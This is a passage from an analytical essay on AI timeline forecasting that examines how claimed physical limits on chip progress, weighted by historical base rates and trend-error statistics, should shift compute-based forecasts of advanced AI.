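New designs are also taking longer to reach factories. Researchers described fin-shaped transistors in the late 1990s, and Intel was selling them by about 2012. Researchers described gate-all-around transistors in the mid-2000s, but TSMC began volume production only in December 2025. For lithography after EUV, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes proposals presented in 2026 for shorter wavelengths and beams of helium atoms, and notes that much of the necessary infrastructure is missing.

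Iwai, who compiled one of the lists of failed limits, agrees with the pessimists. In *Impact of electron device miniaturization on computing*, Iwai (2018) put the ultimate limit at the spacing between atoms, about 0.3 nanometres. He estimated that tunnelling would stop a transistor from switching off at about 3 nanometres. He expected a practical limit before either, around 2028, when the drawbacks of shrinking would outweigh the benefits.

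Rising difficulty has usually slowed a trend without stopping it. Component counts after 1975, DRAM capacity and disk density after 2010 all kept growing, but more slowly. Clock speed is the main case of a trend that nearly stopped. Researchers are also still demonstrating improvements. Live in the Future (2026) reports that in June 2026 IBM demonstrated a process that fits about 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, nearly twice as many as in its 2021 demonstration. That is growth of about 15% a year, compared with 41% for a doubling every two years. IBM's research director said production could begin in as little as five years, but the article calls that too optimistic.

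## How AI timeline models use hardware trends

A compute-based timeline model estimates how much effective compute an AI capability requires, forecasts how fast developers will acquire it, and gives the date when they are projected to have enough. A hardware ceiling usually affects such a model through price-performance. The best-known model, from 2020, got price-performance about right. The larger errors in that model and later ones were about algorithms and AI's contribution to its own development.

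### The common structure

The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* from Epoch AI has separate parts for the compute required, algorithmic progress, investment, and the availability and cost of computing. If effective compute grows at a steady rate,

years to wait = log(compute required ÷ compute today) ÷ log(yearly growth).

Suppose that each year spending grows by a factor of 3.6, algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3 and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.4. Measured in logarithms, spending then accounts for 47% of the growth in effective compute, algorithms for 40% and price-performance for only 12%.

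The computing power required for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, is much less certain than the growth rates. Early forecasters based their estimates of it on the human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. He first estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. Supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, before his original date for AGI, but nobody knew how to use them to build it.

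### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, defined as AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train such a system from several comparisons with biology. The estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the computation a person's brain does while they grow up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on all of animal evolution.

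Cotra assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, and level off after improving about a millionfold. That gain takes 20 doublings, so at full pace the ceiling was 50 years away, two decades after the median date. The ceiling mattered mainly for the comparisons that required the most compute.

Cotra's forecast of 32% annual growth in computation per dollar has held up well. Measured growth since then ranges from about 25% a year for like-for-like data-centre GPUs to 49% for the whole market. Cotra also expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025, and Grok 4's run would have cost about $1.2 billion at 2024 rental prices.

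Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, which is roughly a fourfold gain over five years. At 3 times a year, the lower of the figures forecasters now commonly use, the gain over the same period is about 240-fold.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. One reason was a one-time increase in her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. Most of her other reasons concerned what AI would need to learn and how fast it was already improving.

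### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's model assumes hardware improves at a preset rate. Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* makes that rate depend on research. His model divides hardware and software research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. Better AI then speeds up chip research, which supplies more compute for better AI. Diminishing returns slow this loop, because each improvement takes more research than the last.

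With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in about 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute has grown and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, calculates investment inside the model instead of assuming it, and includes adjustment costs, which make a very rapid build-up expensive. Its median settings give 2034.

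### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25x a year until December 2027 and that the leading company's share of it would grow 1.5x a year, so that company's compute would grow about 3.4x a year.

| Forecast | Assumed growth per year | What happened |
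|---|---|---|
| Cotra, operations per dollar | 1.32 times | 1.25 to 1.49 times |
| Cotra, algorithms | 1.26 to 1.41 times | About 3 to 6 times |
| AI 2027, world AI compute | 2.25 times | 2.6 times in the year to November 2026 |
| AI 2027, leading company's compute | 3.4 times | Spending alone grew 3 to 4 times |

The last row uses estimates by You for OpenAI and Anthropic. If each dollar bought 25% more computing every year, their compute grew by a factor of 3.8 to 5. The hardware forecast in a scenario that many readers considered extreme was therefore slightly too low.

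The group's newer model, from December 2025, starts from the time horizon rather than the brain. The time horizon is a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. The forecasters guess what horizon would be enough to automate all of a company's coding, convert that into effective compute, and simulate how compute, staff and AI itself contribute to reaching it. They expect compute growth to slow as chip production, energy and investment run short.

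The new model's forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2031, five years later than the old model's. About one year of the difference came from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and another from counting the compute that experiments need. The largest part, two years, came from a lower estimate of how much early AI speeds up research. In most of the simulations, software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI.

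In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added other ways to set the requirement. They preferred one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation. Their forecast dates hardly changed.

Three months later the forecast dates changed a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

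The forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, and the median date for an AI that could replace the best human researchers became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of the forecasters now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

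A ceiling on chips in the 2030s would not affect these dates. A large cluster takes one to two years to build, so developers have already ordered most of the hardware they will use in 2027. The forecasts depend instead on one company's rate of progress, and outsiders cannot properly check the estimate of that rate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If AGI takes until the late 2030s, hardware limits will matter again, because budgets will be growing more slowly by then.

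### Distant limits and near ones

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's assumptions about timelines in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and they treat the ultimate physical limits to computing as too distant to affect this. They are surely right about the limits, because Lloyd's bound for a kilogram of matter is more than 35 orders of magnitude above the speed of an H100. Even chips that became ten times faster every year would need over 35 years to reach it.

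But this settles little about the next decade. In Meindl's terms, Shah and colleagues dismiss the fundamental limits, while developers run into limits at the circuit and system levels. To do a much larger training run in 2029, for example, a company needs memory, packaging and a site with enough power.

These nearer limits could slow the paper's own scenario for rapid progress. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that automated research will produce more AI systems and more efficient ones, which then do more research. Better software can make each system more efficient, but running more systems takes more chips.

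### How far slower compute growth would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues calculated what happens to time horizons if compute grows more slowly. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

time horizon = F(A × C)

In the second, algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

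Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. When experimental compute grows steadily, A settles into growing at λ/β times the same rate. Both sources of progress then follow compute, so

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

where research compute covers training and experiments. If compute growth halves, so does growth in time horizons.

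Whitfill and colleagues projected compute from OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, which roughly follow the past trend until about 2028 and then fall below it. They compared the resulting dates with those from a simple extrapolation.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| Tasks of one week, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| Tasks of one month, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Tasks of one month, 80% reliability | 7 years |

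Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

The central assumption is that the constant relating time horizon to compute does not change. One test compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since each family uses the same algorithms throughout. Time horizon rose with compute along nearly straight lines on a logarithmic graph, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for inefficient training. But the lines bent slightly at the top. If that bend is real, the milestone of a one-week time horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

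These delays come entirely from spending. Whitfill and colleagues assume that operations per dollar keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate, so a hardware ceiling would cause a further delay, which their model can also help estimate. In OpenAI's data, research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling about every seven months. The table assumes that the two keep growing at nearly the same rate as each other and shows how long the time horizon would take to double.

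| Spending on research compute | Price-performance grows 1.4 times a year | Price-performance stops |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.3 times a year, as in the past | 7 months | 10 months |
| Grows 1.2 times a year | 16 months | 46 months |

A halt in price-performance improvements matters far more once budgets stop growing rapidly, as with effective compute in the first section. Forecasters can therefore largely ignore price-performance only if they expect AGI before the spending boom ends.

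The model leaves out the possibility behind the November forecasts, that AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results hold only until such an acceleration begins. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version assumes the number of researchers grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, and the supply of AI labour could grow much faster.

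### How much progress comes from algorithms

Forecasters usually measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it saves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how better software shifts the curve of capability against training compute, so that a developer reaches the same capability with less compute. Estimates of the yearly saving differ widely.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Basis |
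|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6 times | Many benchmarks combined into one scale |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times (2 to 37) | Time horizons |
| Patel and Han | About 1.9 times | Small training runs, 2019–2025 |

The last row comes from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They trained small models on each year's public recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall.

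*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Anson Ho and colleagues in December 2025, estimates that algorithms are improving slightly faster than training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year. By that estimate, algorithms account for 53% of the growth in effective compute, rather than about 40%.

Kaplan goes further, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic can compare its own training runs, which outsiders cannot do, and the small size of most of its 2026 runs supports the claim. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports scores from Kaplan's article that also support it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning,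 in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This also uses compute, so hardware may account for part of the gain.

Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish concludes that capabilities could improve faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the training compute threshold for their rules from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

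Epoch AI takes nearly the opposite view in *AI in 2030*, arguing that compute scaling drives progress and that algorithms matter mainly because they allow the use of more compute. Some algorithms work better at larger scale, which is some evidence for this view. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times at 10¹⁷, so its advantage roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. If compute had stopped growing at 10¹⁵, most of that gain would not have appeared. The low figure from Patel and Han's small runs fits this pattern.

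Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but expects the effect to be small. Companies probably compare new algorithms with ones only a few months old, and compute grows little in that time, so they would keep most of the gains they measure if compute stopped growing. Davidson's numbers are invented for illustration, and he asks companies to publish the data that would show how large the effect is.

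### Algorithms need experiments

Researchers find most algorithmic improvements by running experiments, which take compute even when the resulting algorithm works at any scale. Kaplan, who gives algorithms the dominant role, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. AI 2027 forecast that the leading company would devote 35% of its compute to experiments by the end of 2027, more than to its training runs.

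Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies this to METR's estimate, using a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, since otherwise they would have to wait for experiments. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably did so, and that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

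If AI labour caused most of the acceleration, progress could continue through a chip shortage, but if much of it came from extra compute, a shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as training. The exponents suggest something in between, but they are rough estimates from a period when labour and compute grew together. Nobody has yet observed a leading developer with abundant AI labour and a fixed supply of chips.

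### AI that improves chips

AI could also speed up hardware progress, so that hardware would reach any physical limit sooner. Davidson's takeoff model includes this effect. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model leaves it out, but Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted for it by hand. Lifland raised the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of fully automated coding from 43% to 60%, largely because AI might by then be improving chips, factories and the wider economy.

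Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's middle estimate of the efficiency limit for conventional chips is about 140 times the GB200's 16-bit operations per joule, with a likely range of 30 to 700 times. The table shows how long chipmakers would take to reach that limit if efficiency now grows 40% a year and AI multiplies that pace.

| Pace of chip progress | Low limit (30 times) | Middle (140 times) | High limit (700 times) |
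|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 years | 15 years | 19 years |
| 3 times as fast | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 6.5 years |
| 10 times as fast | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it rises 140-fold in less than two years, so a 140-fold gain from conventional chips could not sustain a very long acceleration on its own. Developers would also need more factories, better software or a different kind of chip.

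The bottom row is also unrealistic for the near future. AI can speed up chip design, but most of the easy design gains, such as lower-precision numbers and matrix units, are already in use. Further progress depends more on new materials and transistors, which engineers have to test on real wafers. Fin-shaped and gate-all-around transistors each took well over a decade to go from the laboratory to volume production. Lifland accepts that hardware research has longer lead times than software research, but thinks a year might be enough for automation to make a substantial difference.

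Optical or reversible chips could in principle exceed the limit for conventional chips, and an AI might work out how to build them sooner than people would. Making them would still require new factories, tools and suppliers. X-ray lithography failed at that stage, and EUV was delayed there by more than a decade.

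## How much to discount a claimed ceiling

A claimed ceiling should move a forecast by the delay it would cause, multiplied by the probability that it holds. The track record of past claims gives a rough estimate of the probability, and a simple timeline model gives the delay. But forecasts based on trends also go wrong when nobody has claimed a ceiling, so a forecaster should estimate the size of those ordinary errors first.

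### How wrong trends are without a ceiling

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat falling costs as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost drops by an average percentage plus or minus a surprise, and the next year starts from wherever that leaves it. If someone extrapolates the average, the error has the variance

K² × (t + t²/m).

Here t is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the standard deviation of those changes. Costs are in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.7 means about a factor of two. The t in the brackets comes from yearly deviations from the trend, which accumulate. The t²/m comes from misjudging the trend itself, which adds more error with each year of extrapolation. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back.

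Farmer and Lafond's data on transistor prices cover 37 yearly changes, with an average fall of 39% a year and a K of 0.24. For a ten-year forecast the variance is

0.24² × (10 + 10²/37) ≈ 0.73,

and its square root is 0.86, a factor of about 2.4. The trend says that transistors will become 148 times cheaper in ten years, and about two-thirds of outcomes should fall between 63 and 350 times.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, as if from past dates. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of fast progress tend to follow one another. A version that allows for this fits well, although they chose its one extra parameter to match the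 errors. This version widens the transistor range to between 47 and 470 times. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though they had few data that far out.

The test probably understates how often progress stops, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Forecasting from cumulative output instead of time, as Mack's learning curve does, helps little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

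The formula can also be applied to GPUs, with some guesswork about K. Epoch AI's market-wide series is too short for estimating K because it contains only two yearly changes. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. The longer series from Our World in Data grew 39% a year for 14 years. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also improve less steadily, and their fitted line gives a K of about 0.27 for that growth rate.

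With the wider version of the formula, the five-year forecast is a 5.2-fold gain in price-performance, with a likely range of 2.1 to 13. If price-performance stopped improving after two years, the gain would be 1.9-fold. Ordinary trend error already gives about a one-in-seven chance of a gain that small or smaller. Some of the past errors behind this range came from trends that broke, so a forecaster who uses the range and then applies a full discount for a ceiling partly counts the same risk twice.

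### A base rate for ceiling claims

Laplace's rule is a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases. If s of n past ceilings held, the chance that the next one will hold is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

The rule adds to the record one imaginary ceiling that held and one that failed, so that a short run of failures doesn't imply that ceilings never hold.

Iwai's list contains three barriers that the industry has clearly passed, at 1, 0.25 and 0.1 microns. Hoeneisen and Mead's minimum channel length and the 2001 roadmap's limit for optical lithography bring the total to five. None held, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a (0 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 14%, chance that the next claimed ceiling will hold. This estimate depends heavily on which cases are counted.

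| Cases counted | Held | Total | Chance that the next ceiling holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five passed barriers | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| The same five, plus clock speed | 1 | 6 | 25% |
| The five treated as one case | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| The five as one case, plus clock speed | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| All eleven hardware-limit forecasts compared earlier | 3 | 11 | 31% |
| The eleven sorted into seven groups | 2 | 7 | 33% |

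There is a good argument for treating the five barriers as one case, since they all concern how small engineers can make a transistor or print a line, and the same improvements in lenses, materials and transistor shapes overcame several of them. But with only one or two real cases, the imaginary ones largely determine the estimates, so 33% and 50% mostly reflect ignorance.

The last two rows are more useful because they cover more kinds of hardware. The seven groups are feature size, wasted space on chips, leakage and power, processor and memory design, disks, cables, and flash. The ceilings on wasted space and on leakage held. Grouping the cases hardly changes the result, which suggests a starting point of about 30%.

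That figure is for the quantity the forecaster said would hit a ceiling. AI forecasters care more about operations per dollar, and no ceiling stopped that from improving in any of the seven groups. Zero out of seven gives 11%. Neither figure is precise, because nobody has compiled a complete list of such forecasts.

### Adjusting for the particular claim

A base rate treats a guess about lens sizes and a calculation of leakage current as equally good. Four questions help to separate them.

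| Question | The ceiling is more likely to hold if | It is less likely to hold if |
|---|---|---|
| At which level is the limit? | It comes from a law of nature that real machines are already close to | It comes from one design of device, circuit or system |
| What does the claim assume? | The forecaster can calculate how much room is left, as Moore did in 1975 | The key value is simply today's best practice |
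| Is a workaround in development? | Candidates exist only in laboratories | A factory is already running or testing one |
| Who would pay for it? | Few buyers would gain, as with larger wafers | Buyers are already paying much more for better hardware |

A single claim can rest on limits at several levels. Taur based the 20-nanometre limit for planar transistors on the heat energy of electrons, tunnelling through the gate oxide, and the distance over which the drain's electric field reaches into the channel. Only cooling can change the heat energy, but high-k insulators and fin-shaped transistors later eased the other two limits. Someone who examined each factor in 2002 could have seen that the last two depended on the material or the design.

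A limit with "no known solution" may still have a workaround. For example, the 1999 roadmap warned of a "red brick wall" at 100 nanometres that could block further shrinking by 2005. According to a passage quoted in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, the 2001 edition repeated the warning and then reported that progress was still accelerating.

The date of a claimed ceiling needs a separate discount from its value. One part of Iwai's 2009 paper puts the 5-nanometre gate limit between 2020 and 2030, while the summary puts it another 20 to 30 years away, between 2029 and 2039. Both estimates rest on the same physics and the same six remaining generations. A forecaster should therefore spread the date of a ceiling over a decade or so, even when its value seems reliable.

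The size of each adjustment is a matter of judgement. The first two questions separate the eleven forecasts almost perfectly, but only because the outcomes are now known. A cautious rule is to let each answer change the odds by no more than a factor of two.

One example is the claim that the price-performance of AI chips will stop improving within two years, a more specific version of Dettmers's forecast. The base rate of 31% equals odds of 4 to 9.

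- Number formats have little room left to shrink, and anyone can calculate how little. This doubles the odds, to 8 to 9.
- Better memory, optical links and 2-nanometre processes are already in production. This halves them, to 4 to 9.
- Buyers are willing to pay. In constant dollars, Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's GB300 at 5.5 times that of the P100 in 2016. This halves the odds again, to 2 to 9, or 18%.

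Starting from 11% instead, the same adjustments give 6%. The calculations below use 18%, the more pessimistic of the two.

AI chip buyers' willingness to pay is historically unusual. The National Academies appendix on chip limits noted that the number of transistors per chip had risen by about eight orders of magnitude while the price range of chips stayed almost constant. Chipmakers in those decades had to fund each workaround by selling more chips at about the same price, while AI chipmakers can also charge more for each chip.

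### From a ceiling to a date

Suppose some AI capability needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers use today. Each year, better algorithms add 0.78 orders of magnitude, higher spending adds 0.50 and better price-performance adds 0.15. The total is 1.43 a year, so the capability arrives after about 4.2 years (6 ÷ 1.43).

Now suppose price-performance stops improving after two years. By then effective compute has grown by 2.86 orders of magnitude. The other 3.14 accumulate at 1.28 a year, so the capability arrives after

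2 + 3.14 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 4.5 years.

The halt costs about three months. If the capability needs 20 orders of magnitude, it arrives after 15.4 years instead of 14.0.

Weighting these delays by 18% gives an average delay of 17 days in the first case and three months in the second. An average is a poor summary because the delay happens in full if the ceiling holds and not at all otherwise. A forecaster who wants a probability for each date should run the model with and without the ceiling, then combine the results with weights of 18% and 82%.

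So far the example assumes that budgets keep growing and that algorithms improve at the same pace however much compute researchers have. The next table relaxes both assumptions. Each cell gives the years until the capability arrives, first if it needs 6 orders of magnitude and then if it needs 20.

| What happens after two years | Algorithms independent of compute | Partly tied to compute | Fully tied to compute |
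|---|---|---|---|
| Everything keeps growing | 4.2 / 14.0 | 4.2 / 14.0 | 4.2 / 14.0 |
| Price-performance stops | 4.5 / 15.4 | 4.6 / 16.3 | 4.9 / 17.6 |
| Spending levels off | 5.4 / 20.4 | 6.8 / 28 | 11.5 / 54 |
| Both | 6.0 / 24.0 | 9.3 / 42 | Growth fades away |

The last column follows the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of research compute. Compute used to grow by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by 0.78, so each order of magnitude of compute brings 1.2 orders of magnitude of algorithmic efficiency. If compute stops growing, algorithms in the model still improve, but more and more slowly. If ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (a β of 1), ten years of research on a fixed stock of chips would make algorithms only about 19 times as efficient. At the old pace, that gain would take less than two years.

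The middle column uses Greenblatt's exponents for labour and compute, as Tadepalli does:

growth of algorithms = 0.78 × (0.55 + 0.45 × growth of compute ÷ 0.65)

This assumes that labour keeps growing as fast as compute used to. Whitfill and colleagues note in an appendix that if labour and compute slow down together, the result is the same as in the fully tied case. That could easily happen when AI systems do the research, since they run on the same scarce chips.

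The other reason to tie algorithms to compute is that some algorithms work better at larger scale. Davidson suggests testing new algorithms at the previous year's scale to see how much of the gain remains. In an invented example, a gain of about 3 times falls to 2.5 times at the smaller scale. If the real effect were that size, the correct figure would be closer to the first column than to the last.

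If budgets grow, the delay from a hardware ceiling is the difference between "Price-performance stops" and "Everything keeps growing", which is about five months for 6 orders of magnitude and partly tied algorithms. If budgets don't grow, the delay is the difference between "Both" and "Spending levels off", which is about two and a half years under the same assumptions.

The probability that the ceiling holds also depends on spending. The 18% estimate halved the odds because buyers were paying for workarounds. If budgets level off, that adjustment no longer applies and the probability returns to 31%. The average delay then rises from less than one month to nine. A ceiling is therefore most likely to hold when budgets are flat, which is also when it would change the forecast most. A model that draws spending and hardware progress independently will miss this connection.

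### The example with late-2026 inputs

Epoch AI's November 2026 figures are slightly higher than those in the example. The cost of the largest training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 a year (0.54 orders of magnitude), and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 (0.17). The cost figure looks reasonable, since it lies between Epoch AI's estimates of how fast OpenAI's and Anthropic's total compute spending is growing.

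Algorithms are the least certain input. The table keeps the requirement at 6 orders of magnitude and shows what happens at different rates.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Arrival, no ceiling | Arrival if price-performance stops after two years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.1 years | 5.6 years | 6 months |
| 6 times | 4.0 years | 4.3 years | 3 months |
| 16 times | 3.1 years | 3.2 years | 6 weeks |
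| 60 times | 2.4 years | 2.4 years | 11 days |

The 6-fold figure is from Epoch AI's work on combined benchmarks. The two highest come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. It tracks the models that needed the least training compute to reach a given level of capability between 2023 and 2025. This measures how fast followers catch up, often by copying others' methods, so it probably overstates how fast the leaders can reach new levels of capability. The paper gives 3 times a year as the standard older estimate, which covers only the initial training of models from 2012 to 2023.

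Algorithmic trends can also run out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a large part of past gains to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2017–2018, and another part to a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against training data. Developers cannot repeat either gain, just as chip designers cannot go from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers twice. Someone who discounts the hardware trend for its one-off gains should do the same for algorithms. A mistake about algorithms matters more, because lowering their rate of progress from 6 to 3 times a year delays arrival by a year, about four times the delay from a complete halt in price-performance gains.

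Several other uncertainties affect the date at least as much as the ceiling does. A one-standard-deviation error in the five-year GPU trend is a factor of 2.5, which shifts the date by about three months in either direction. Raising the requirement tenfold adds eight months. Company decisions also affect the date. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would postpone the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is more than twice the average delay from the hardware ceiling, which is still 17 days with the new inputs.

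The inputs may also be a poor fit for some companies. In the article 机器之心 describes, Kaplan argues that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. For such a company, a ceiling on chips would slow progress mainly by limiting experiments and other work that supports training. The first column of the earlier table leaves out that effect, so it would be the wrong one to use.

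### Two simpler rules

Many people skip these calculations and use one of two rules. Among people who know the history, the more popular rule is to ignore ceilings until they actually limit progress. *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS* argues for this rule by listing barriers that Brillouët judged to have failed. The rule would have been more accurate than most pessimistic forecasts about lithography, disks and cables.

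Waiting for proof of a ceiling before lowering a forecast fails when the limit is firm and arrives suddenly. In 2005 clock rates still looked on track, so a forecaster who waited for proof would have assumed they would keep doubling every two years from 3.8 GHz and predicted 86 GHz for 2014, more than 20 times the actual figure.

Waiting to see whether a ceiling binds also takes a long time, because noise in the trend makes a halt hard to detect. With the GPU numbers used above, price-performance would have to stay flat for about seven years before it fell two standard deviations below the trend. Short pauses, such as the one that ended in mid-2024, are therefore weak evidence of a ceiling.

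The opposite rule is to stop the trend at the stated limit. This rule takes account of physics, and it would have worked for clock speed if the forecaster had used the right warning. But someone who applied it to the 100-nanometre wall would have expected no finer lines after 2005. Today's half-pitch is about 10.5 nanometres, which fits about 90 times as many features into the same area as 100 nanometres would. The rule also treats the capped quantity as the whole trend. A forecaster who assumed that all growth in computing would stop when clock rates did would have missed nearly everything that GPUs have done since.

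For short timelines, the choice between the rules makes little difference. With late-2026 inputs and growing budgets, ignoring the ceiling gives a timeline of 4.0 years and accepting it gives 4.3. But with flat budgets and partly tied algorithms, they differ by more than two years.

The AI Futures Project takes a middle course by modelling growth in compute and human labour as slowing over time. It therefore doesn't have to name a date for a ceiling, and if AI doesn't arrive early, the possible dates spread over many more years. The drawback is that a single gradual slowdown covers chips, power and money together, so a forecaster who hears a new claim about memory bandwidth, for example, still has to work out how much of its effect the model already includes.
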